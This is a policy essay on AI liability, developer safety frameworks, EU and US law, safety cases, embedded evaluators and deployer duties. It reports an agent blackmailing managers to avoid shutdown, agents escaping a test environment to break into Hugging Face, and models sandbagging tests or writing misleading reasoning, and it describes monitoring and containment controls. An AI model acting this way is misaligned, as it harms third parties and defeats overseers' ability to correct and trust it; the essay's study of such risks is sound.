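The number of deployers makes this difficult. No single deployer would pay $400,000 for something worth $1,000 to it, and once the developer improves the model, deployers that refused to contribute benefit too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar problem with checking an agent's work. A deployer that checks carefully produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others can use, but it pays the full cost, so deployers as a group check too little.

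The developer could instead build the safeguard first and then charge more for the model, but buyers will pay more only if they can tell that the model is safer. In Shavell's example, diners know how common food poisoning is in general but not which restaurants are clean, so a restaurant that improves its hygiene cannot charge more for it. Without liability, all the restaurants stay dirtier than diners would like. Most of the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* had no published safety test results, so buyers may often be unable to tell which agents are safer.

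Even well-informed buyers may not pay a developer enough to justify its spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The provider spends money on safety before it negotiates a fee with each firm separately, and it receives only part of what the extra safety is worth. Under a subscription, it in effect multiplies the gain from a safer model by its bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. In the invented example, a developer that could capture 30% of the $1m benefit would not spend $400,000 to create it, while one that could capture half would.

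Tsoy finds that the firms would sometimes be willing, as a group, to pay the provider for more safety, but they do not do so when they negotiate separately. Competition generally leads the firms themselves to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. In Tsoy's analysis, making the provider liable changes little, because the firms pay for that liability through higher fees. A legal minimum for the safety of the provider's model raises overall safety, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. These results depend on the assumed formulas, identical firms and perfect enforcement. They cover only smaller errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes.

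Some risks fall on businesses that have no contract with the developer. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines agents that log in to a person's account on a third-party platform to shop or make bookings. The platform and its other users bear part of the risk, so the agent's provider has too little reason to reduce it. Zhang and Xu propose requiring platforms to admit agents that meet a verifiable safety standard and allowing them to refuse the rest. This would give providers a reason to take care before an accident happens, but someone would have to write and enforce the standard.

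Customers who get hurt usually take no part in negotiations between firms. If neither the developer nor the deployers were liable to those customers, the firms would have little to bargain about beyond the risk of losing business.

### The liability matrix

Contracts can also make matters worse if a powerful developer uses them to pass its duties to smaller firms. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues argue in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) that the last firm in the chain may lack the knowledge or technical means to correct a fault. They propose making developers and deployers jointly responsible for quickly correcting unlawful results from AI systems in continuous use, and barring developers from passing that duty down the chain by contract.

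Their proposal comes from a matrix for deciding who should be liable, based on whether a system needs regular updating and whether problems come from outside changes or from people's behaviour, such as attempts to trick the system.

| Source of the problem | Deployed once | Updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Outside changes, such as new conditions or missing data | Developer | Developer |
| Strategic behaviour, such as attacks or gaming the system | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

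Kretschmer and colleagues illustrate the first column with a car park that reads number plates. If the country changes the design of its plates, the developer should supply an update. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the car park is responsible. Their example for the second column is a chat system built on a language model. The developer should improve its answers in languages with little training data. The developer and the deployer should both guard against people who feed the system biased data, because it keeps learning from its users and both firms influence how it learns. Kretschmer and colleagues would put liability first on a company that adapts an open model for its own purposes.

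The matrix is easier to apply than a calculation of costs, but it leaves the costs out. The owner of the car park might be the cheapest cost avoider after a change of plates, since it will see cars stuck at the barrier before the developer hears about them. The refund agent is also hard to place in the matrix, because the laboratory's new version caused the trouble, not a change in the outside world or someone gaming the system. Kretschmer and colleagues designed the matrix mainly for problems with data, and agents can fail for reasons that have more to do with their permissions.

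### Developers as least-cost avoiders

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that researchers who analyse AI liability in terms of overall welfare tend to find that developers are the cheapest cost avoiders. The deployer is less able to prevent harm when the system is more autonomous or when the developer knows much more about it. Some of these researchers worry that heavier liability for developers could discourage innovation or delay the adoption of safer technology, but they are unsure how serious these effects would be.

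In the invented example, who should take precautions depends on the agent's autonomy. Suppose the agent becomes so fast that the deployers' staff catch only one accident in five, instead of four in five. With the developer's safeguard in place, the $2,000 check then prevents only $1,000 of harm, so deployers should stop paying for it and leave prevention to the developer.

Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, expect that AI systems will not be fully autonomous for the foreseeable future, so they want liability rules that give each party along the value chain a reason to reduce accidents. Agents have become much more capable since 2022, which weakens this premise for some tasks. But deployers still decide which tasks to give an agent, and that decision can matter more than whether anyone reviews the agent's actions afterwards.

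### Firms that cannot pay

Liability gives a firm a reason to take care only up to the amount it can lose. In the invented example, a deployer's safeguard lowers the chance of an accident by 0.8 percentage points. That saves a firm that can pay the full $1m an average of $8,000 a year. A firm with $100,000 would go bankrupt after an accident and lose only that much, so it would save $800 a year, less than the $2,000 the safeguard costs. Any deployer with less than $250,000 would skip it. A negligence rule does slightly better because a careful firm owes nothing, which lowers the threshold to $200,000. This fits Schäfer and Schönenberger's finding that any shortfall in payment weakens care under strict liability, while only a large shortfall does under negligence.

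Many firms in the middle of the AI supply chain are small, which is one argument for putting more liability on developers with more money. But that liability could also push small firms out of the market. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that companies selling agents will eventually compete on how much capital they have to cover the cost of failures. Kretschmer and colleagues warn that a heavy burden on developers would favour the largest ones.

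Trout argues that a catastrophe could cost more than the largest developers can pay, so developers would take too little care to prevent one even if the law made them fully liable.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can restore the missing incentive. Suppose every deployer must insure against the full $1m. An insurer that can check for the safeguard might charge about $2,000 a year with it and $10,000 without, plus its own costs. Even the firm with $100,000 would then pay for the safeguard, since it saves $8,000 a year in premiums. The insurance has to be compulsory because such a firm's own expected loss without the safeguard is only $1,000 a year, less than either premium, so it would not buy insurance by choice.

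If an insurer can't tell careful firms from careless ones and charges them the same, both have even less reason to take care than they would without insurance, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that insurers have started to sell policies for AI liability, and warns that insurance risks moral hazard unless liability depends on measures such as verified limits on what an agent can do.

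Insurers also have no reason to prevent losses they do not cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that the scope of liability limits what insurance can achieve. It adds that if insurers prove very good at reducing some kind of harm, that is a reason to make AI developers more liable for it.

### The nuclear precedent

Trout's model for catastrophic AI risks is the nuclear power industry, where insurance is compulsory and liability is strict, limited (capped by law) and exclusive (borne entirely by one party). Trout would apply the same terms to developers of the most advanced models for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have.

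Trout argues that a legal cap on liability set well above developers' wealth, and backed by insurance, would make them pay more, because bankruptcy already limits what they pay. He suggests that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would mostly reduce activity and do little to make developers more careful. He also thinks the most successful developers are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the risks, and that insurance premiums would make them face a cost they would otherwise ignore.

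Nuclear insurers help oversee the safety of the plants they cover. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers harm to third parties, sends engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations. Power companies also own a separate insurer, whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute showed them to the company's board and the public regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. Trout expects AI insurers to act similarly, because they would have to pool their money to cover very large losses and so would not compete with one another.

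The comparison with nuclear power has weaknesses. Nuclear plants are few and engineers can visit them, while one AI model may run in thousands of settings. Serious nuclear accidents are also so rare that it is difficult to separate the effect of insurance from that of strict public regulation, which Trout does not want insurance to replace. Exclusive liability is the hardest part of the scheme to apply to AI. Nuclear liability generally falls on the company that runs the plant, which is more like an AI deployer than a developer. Placing all liability on the developer would repeat the $5.4m outcome of the invented example, in which deployers have no reason to take care. Trout accepts this because he expects deployers to have little influence over catastrophes caused by highly autonomous systems. That is plausible if a model fails in the same way everywhere, but less so if a deployer connected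 it to a power grid without adequate limits.

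## What must a developer do during training, testing and release?

Liability gives a developer a reason to take care, but it does not specify what care involves when a training run starts. Much of that detail comes from developers. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first *frontier safety framework*, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. Laws in California, New York and the EU build on the same idea.

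### One model from training to withdrawal

Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model the company placed in the highest category of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), so its history covers most of the steps a developer must take. OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI starts by naming the risks. Its framework covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks a capability if it can measure the capability and sees a plausible route from it to harm on that scale. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be harm that nobody could have caused on the same scale with the tools of 2021. Three capabilities qualify: helping people make biological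 or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI handles smaller harms, such as a few hundred cancelled flights, separately.

The requirement to measure a capability suits a document built on tests, but it favours risks that are easy to test. A model that deliberately does badly in safety tests could make every other measurement unreliable. OpenAI lists this only as a "research category" for further study. In the meantime, it promises either to find a testing method that avoids the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's capabilities.

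OpenAI then sets *capability thresholds*, the levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance. High models need safeguards before release, while Critical models need them during development, even if OpenAI never plans a release. Setting these levels early makes sense because it is easier to agree on a limit before there is a finished model to sell.

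METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that developers typically test models during training, before deployment and after it. Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert opinion that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability in Astra, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After more testing, it confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It had tightened its monitoring of Astra in early August, before that confirmation, so doubt alone was enough to trigger a safeguard. OpenAI was right to act on doubt, because a model that fails a test many times may still have the ability, and testers need only one success to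 show it.

Choosing the safeguards was harder than the framework implied. It lists what OpenAI must do for a High model, but for a Critical one it requires the company to halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough. OpenAI therefore had to write part of the standard while development of Astra was partly halted, with some training continuing under new controls.

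OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes those controls. The company isolated the computers on which models run code, cut higher-risk work off from the internet, and extended its monitoring. Small detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the work. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, which is one reason a company under competitive pressure might prefer to do less.

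The mix of safeguards changes as more people get access to a model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave. Once employees use the model for their work, it needs to read code and messages, so isolation becomes less practical. The company then depends more on the model's own good behaviour and on limits in the surrounding software.

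Someone must then decide whether to proceed. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra.

The developer has to protect the model's weights throughout. Anyone who steals them can run the model without monitoring and train away its refusals, so a theft would defeat most of the other safeguards. As long as the weights are secure, a developer that hosts its own model can offer the model's riskier abilities only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, refuse certain requests from everyone else, and close accounts that break its terms.

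Finally, the developer needs a way to shut a model down. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of OpenAI's November announcement, describes a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the servers that run its models, so it works even if a research team has forgotten to write its own shutdown procedure. Withdrawing a released model takes longer because customers such as the travel company may have built services on it.

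### What only the model developer can do

The travel company can require approval before its agent cancels bookings, and the software firm can test the finished product, but neither can choose which behaviour to reward during training, examine partly trained versions of the model, or delay its release. If the laboratory hosts the model, it is also the only firm that can see when one person splits a dangerous task across several customers' services.

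Some choices in training also determine whether anyone can supervise the model later. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises against showing this reasoning to the automated graders that score a model's work in training. If the graders see it, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but may not be the reasoning behind its actions. A deployer that later bought the model could then read all of its reasoning and still not know why it acted as it did.

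### What triggers a safeguard, and who decides

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, works in roughly the same way as OpenAI. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The company's tests are meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one of these levels, and Google DeepMind (2025) states that it continues to apply some safeguards before a model gets there. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a written argument that the model is safe before the company can deploy it broadly. In April 2026 DeepMind also added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes them but calls the new section on governance thin, and notes that the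 company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

Anthropic originally tied safeguards to capability levels too. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead has separate chapters on what the whole industry should do, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals, and regular Risk Reports. The goals resemble items in a work plan. In April, for example, Anthropic recorded that it had started two ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how long it should keep data. All full-time staff can read the full roadmap, but the public version omits some details, so employees are better placed than outsiders to notice if Anthropic falls behind on a goal without announcing it.

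These approaches differ mainly on what should prompt a company to act. Thresholds are easier for outsiders to enforce, at least in public argument, because a model either reached the level or did not. But they work badly if the company has not yet decided what the level requires, as OpenAI found with Astra. Regular reports can cover risks that nobody thought to define in advance, but they make it hard for outsiders to identify when the company should have acted and did not. GovAI defends Anthropic's change because it considers honesty about constraints better than commitments a company will not keep, though it thinks the result depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy.

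All three companies leave the decision to proceed with their own people. Of the three, Anthropic has given the most power to a body outside its management, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also helps choose its board. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy, the trust has been able to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, but this does not let it veto a release.

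### What the law requires

Laws make some of these promises mandatory. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models and for those that provide "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers of the most powerful models can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

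| Law | Stage covered | Duty | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | From the model's release onwards | Keep technical documents up to date, inform the firms that build on the model, respect copyright, publish a summary of the training data | The European Commission's AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code's Safety and Security chapter | Development, release and use of models with "systemic risk" | Test the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect the weights | The AI Office, with independent evaluators under the Code |
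| AI Act, Articles 9 to 17 | Design, testing and use of high-risk systems, from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Manage risks, check data, keep logs, write instructions, design for human oversight, run a quality system | Usually the provider itself, sometimes an approved outside body, and national authorities afterwards |
| California's SB 53 | Internal use and release, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report critical incidents | The state's emergency office receives reports, and the Attorney General can sue |
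| New York's RAISE Act | Internal use and release, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California, with faster reporting of incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Recurring, whether or not there is a new release | An annual audit, from 2028 | An auditor |

Article 53 would require the laboratory behind the refund agent to give firms that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to keep that information current. The laboratory should therefore probably tell them if a new version acts on requests the old one would have questioned. But the Article does not specify that level of detail, so a laboratory could argue that such a small change in behaviour is neither a capability nor a limitation.

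Article 55 covers only models whose abilities could cause harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The Code sets out a process much like a company's own framework. Providers must consider at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept and send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers, test models itself, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw one.

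California's law places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have used over 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model. Each must publish a framework covering its thresholds, safeguards, security and use of outside assessors. The company chooses its own thresholds but must do what its framework promises, so a cautious company takes on heavier legal duties than a careless one. That could discourage firms from promising much, although a weak framework also hurts the company when rivals and journalists can read it.

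The rules on incidents differ more than the rules on frameworks. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, while New York gives them 72 hours. The Code's deadlines range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model broke into another company's systems and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is hurt.

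General law can fill part of such a gap. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that poorly secured testing was a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

### Duties of those who build high-risk systems

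Articles 9 to 17 of the AI Act apply mainly to system builders, though a laboratory that sells a finished high-risk product has the same duties. They probably don't apply to the refund agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit, education, policing and essential services. If the same software firm sold an agent to rank job applicants, it would have to follow all of these articles.

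The firm would have to look for foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and reduce them first by changing the design, then by adding safeguards, and only then by warning the employer. It would need to check that its data suited the purpose and look for bias. The system would have to keep logs automatically and come with instructions for employers that gave its accuracy and known limits. The firm would also have to design the product so that a person could understand its output, overrule it and stop it. This requirement comes close to the meaningful control that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted, because it obliges the firm to give the person on duty something useful to do.

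These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Most developers will assess their own compliance before they sell a system. Outside bodies will examine some biometric systems and products that already need outside inspection.

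### Safety cases

A *safety case* argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, whereas a test report only lists results. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. To write one, a company must explain how each piece of evidence supports a conclusion, which lets critics see where the reasoning is weak.

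OpenAI's work with Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, shows how this might look. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls, that they do not try to do so under tough tests, that they have not tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The last claim supports the other evidence, because if a model could plot without leaving a trace in its reasoning, a clean record of internal use would show only that nobody had caught it.

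On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI describes full safety cases as the ideal but acknowledges that AI cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each more capable model behaves in new and complicated ways.

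The guidelines ask developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating, to test their own containment for gaps by attacking it, and to keep records of their agents' actions that nobody can alter. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which training must stop. A monitoring system should alert someone on call and automatically pause the run before harm occurs. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. By November OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process, but no law yet requires them before training.

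The proposal is valuable for its timing. A company that must write a safety case before continuing training can still change the training. If it writes one just before release, it has already spent its money, and employees may have used the model for weeks.

The weakness of a safety case is that whoever writes it usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had been a paperwork exercise, undermined by an assumption that a plane with decades of service must be safe. A new AI model has no such record to examine. A safety case is therefore much more useful if someone with no stake in the launch reads it first and has the power to reject it.

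OpenAI has since suggested something closer to this for the whole industry. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports its proposal that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, so that careful companies do not lose out commercially. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by the company's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), also calls for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Neither proposal would achieve much without an authority that could reject a developer's evidence.

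### Models that stay inside the company

Developers need to start checking a model before release, because it can harm outsiders who have never been offered it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Starting checks at release made sense when a model that only its makers could use seemed to threaten only them. *Internal deployment*, meaning a developer's use of a model within its own organisation, also gives the model access that the public version lacks, such as to the company's code and the tools for training its successors.

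OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that a model rated High in cybersecurity have safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment, and that a model rated Critical in any area have safeguards during development. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and EU law, covers internal use more narrowly. It applies to models in external use and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get round human oversight.

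Of the laws in force, California's is the clearest on internal use, requiring large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage the catastrophic risks it creates, including the risk that a model escapes oversight. Developers must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. New York's law, as amended in 2026, takes the same approach. However, the summaries are confidential and rely on the companies' own assessments, so officials have little to compare them with.

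The EU's position is less clear on whether a developer has duties before release. The AI Act's duties for models generally begin when a provider places one on the market, and the Act exempts research and testing before then. An explanatory passage in the Act also exempts models that a company uses purely internally, if they are not essential to a service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the same passage adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, and Article 55 refers to risks that arise from development. The Code asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life. A developer that kept a powerful model to itself for a year could argue that the duties did not apply, but there would also be arguments that they did, and the Commission has good reason to settle the question before such a case arises.

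The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems clearly cover a system that a company builds for its own use, so an employer that writes software to rank its own job applicants will have a developer's duties as well as a deployer's.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Most of these arrangements depend on what a company reports about itself. Developers have invited outside researchers to test their models for years, but those researchers typically had access to the model and not to its training records or the discussions around it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access".

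Anthropic's arrangement with the AI evaluator METR began in October. Six METR employees received laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what the company and its evaluators understand about its systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without approval, and that Anthropic can request redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data and some details of how the models are built.

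METR can also comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators station inspectors in large banks. The comparison is slightly generous to Anthropic, because a bank cannot ask its inspectors to leave. METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Others, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

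OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. All four firms can see unfinished models, source code and training data where an assessment needs them.

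In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said that this fell well short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If Apollo is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

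The terms on publication matter as much as the access. Apollo, which has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These are real protections, but the evaluator sees only the evidence that bears on a question agreed in advance, and the most useful thing an outsider could find might be a problem that nobody thought to include. The lack of access to messages is therefore a serious limit, because an engineer's worried message to a colleague is a likely place to find such a problem.

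Money and permission also affect evaluators' independence. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it. But both programmes are voluntary, so the companies choose the evaluators and can end the arrangement. The Code of Practice requires signatories to use independent external evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the provider cannot find anyone qualified.

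Illinois's annual audits will be harder for a company to abandon. Audits and evaluations also check different things. METR might find that a model can deceive its monitors, whereas an auditor would more typically check whether the company ran the tests it promised, kept the records and acted on the results. A company could pass the audit even if its framework requires the wrong tests. Conversely, a company could have good scientists and excellent tests but nobody responsible for following up a worrying result.

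Auditors need checking as well. California's new register of AI auditors lets companies and the public look them up, which helps because the profession is young and almost anyone can claim the title. But registration does not show that an auditor is competent to judge a frontier model, and few people outside the laboratories are. Some of the best qualified have worked for the companies they would be auditing, and a rule that excluded all of them might leave Illinois short of auditors in 2028.

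## What must a deployer do when it puts an AI system to work?

An AI developer can test its model thoroughly and still not know that a travel company's cheapest tickets cannot be reissued, or that a strike will double refund requests on Friday. The travel company knows both and can switch off the agent it has deployed, so if it does not deal with risks like these, nobody will.

The 2019 Expert Group gave the example of a retailer that keeps delivering by drone in a heavy, foreseeable storm, and the wind brings a drone down on a passer-by. The drone need not have been defective. Its maker could have printed a wind limit in the manual, but only the retailer could keep the drones on the ground that day, so the experts considered the retailer at fault for flying them.

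Gardhouse and colleagues use "jaggedness" to describe how an agent may match or beat people at some tasks and fail badly at others. A high score on a general test is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will handle a specific task, such as refunds. They conclude that managing an agent's risks has to continue while it is in use. They also warn that some American software suppliers have pushed this work onto customers who had no practical way to do it.

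Under Finding 16 of the Expert Group's report, operators must choose a system that suits both the task and their own skills, then monitor and maintain it. The experts thought operators should bear the risk of lacking the necessary skills, but that it would be unfair for producers to bear none of that risk as the technology becomes harder to master.

Later texts are more detailed. Under Singapore's framework for agents, organisations should limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, build in technical controls, and help users to act responsibly. This framework is guidance. Articles 26 and 27 of the EU's AI Act are binding, but only for high-risk systems, so they do not cover the refund agent. They would cover software that the travel company bought to rank job applicants. Together, the refund agent and the ranking software show most of what a deployer may have to do.

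### Choosing a system and assessing its effects

Before buying the refund agent, the travel company should test it on last month's requests, including the ambiguous ones, and check that its own staff can stop it. It must also decide how many mistakes are acceptable. The Expert Group discussed this question for liability without reaching a final conclusion, but leaned towards comparing a machine with a person at first, and with similar machines on the market once machines outperform people. If a surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would, its performance is clearly poor. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robot's, the hospital might be asked why it didn't buy a better robot, much as it might be asked to justify using an old X-ray machine. By the same reasoning, once refund agents outperform staff, the travel company could not defend its agent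 just by showing that its staff used to make more mistakes.

Some tasks have no error rate to compare because they have no single correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues mention an agent that allocates limited housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. A public body using such an agent needs to know who is likely to lose out, and the *fundamental rights impact assessment* in Article 27 is meant to identify them.

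The deployer must carry out this assessment before first using the system. It has to describe how and how often it will use the system, who will oversee the system, which groups are likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then send the results to the national authority, though the Article does not require it to wait for permission. If circumstances change, it must update the assessment.

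Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, says the European Parliament secured the duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights because the Commission's proposal, which was mainly a product safety law, did too little to protect those rights. He calls the lack of good methods for assessing such risks the "elephant in the room" of the Act. The duty covers only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary employer that uses AI to rank applicants. However, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, such an employer must use the provider's information in any data protection assessment it has to carry out. A company that puts a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use may legally become the agent's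 provider.

### Limiting the task and the permissions

In one Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had a broad goal and access to internal emails. It learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal personal information it had found there unless they changed their minds. Better training might prevent this, but a deployer who knows nothing about training would also prevent it by not giving the agent the emails.

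For the refund agent, the most useful limits concern money and cancellations. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 refunds a day, gets 0.5% of them wrong, and loses $400 on each mistake. That comes to ten mistakes and $4,000 a day. If the company requires a person to approve any refund above $100, the agent can lose at most $100 on each unchecked refund, so ten unchecked mistakes would cost at most $1,000.

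The $1,000 figure holds only while the error rate stays at 0.5%. If a new version of the model got 10% of refunds wrong, it would make 200 mistakes a day, and the unapproved ones could cost up to $20,000. The figure also counts only money the company pays out. If the agent wrongly cancels a $90 ticket, the passenger may have to spend $400 on another one. A daily limit on cancellations would help with both problems, because it does not depend on the error rate or the ticket price.

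### Assigning and training the people in charge

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and, if they control the input data, ensure it is relevant and representative enough. An employer that gave its applicant-ranking software only the applications from one branch might breach the data requirement even if the software worked perfectly.

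The Expert Group illustrates training with the example of an airline that buys a plane with a new AI feature in its autopilot. In very exceptional circumstances, the feature could cause a crash unless the pilot disables it. A pilot who has never heard of the feature has no real chance to do so, so the manufacturer has to tell the airline about it and perhaps offer courses. The airline has to learn about the feature, train its pilots, and have them share their experience of it.

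One training duty in the AI Act, Article 4, also applies to the refund agent, because since February 2025 it has covered staff who work with any AI system. It originally required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that these staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that since July companies need only take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. A short online course might now satisfy the law, but it would not teach a supervisor at the travel company what a wrong cancellation looks like in the booking records.

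### Logging and monitoring

Deployers of high-risk systems must keep the systems' logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control the logs. The software firm often stores them, so if the travel company's contract gives it no access, it may have nothing to keep. Six months may also be too short for a rejected applicant who begins a claim in the eighth month.

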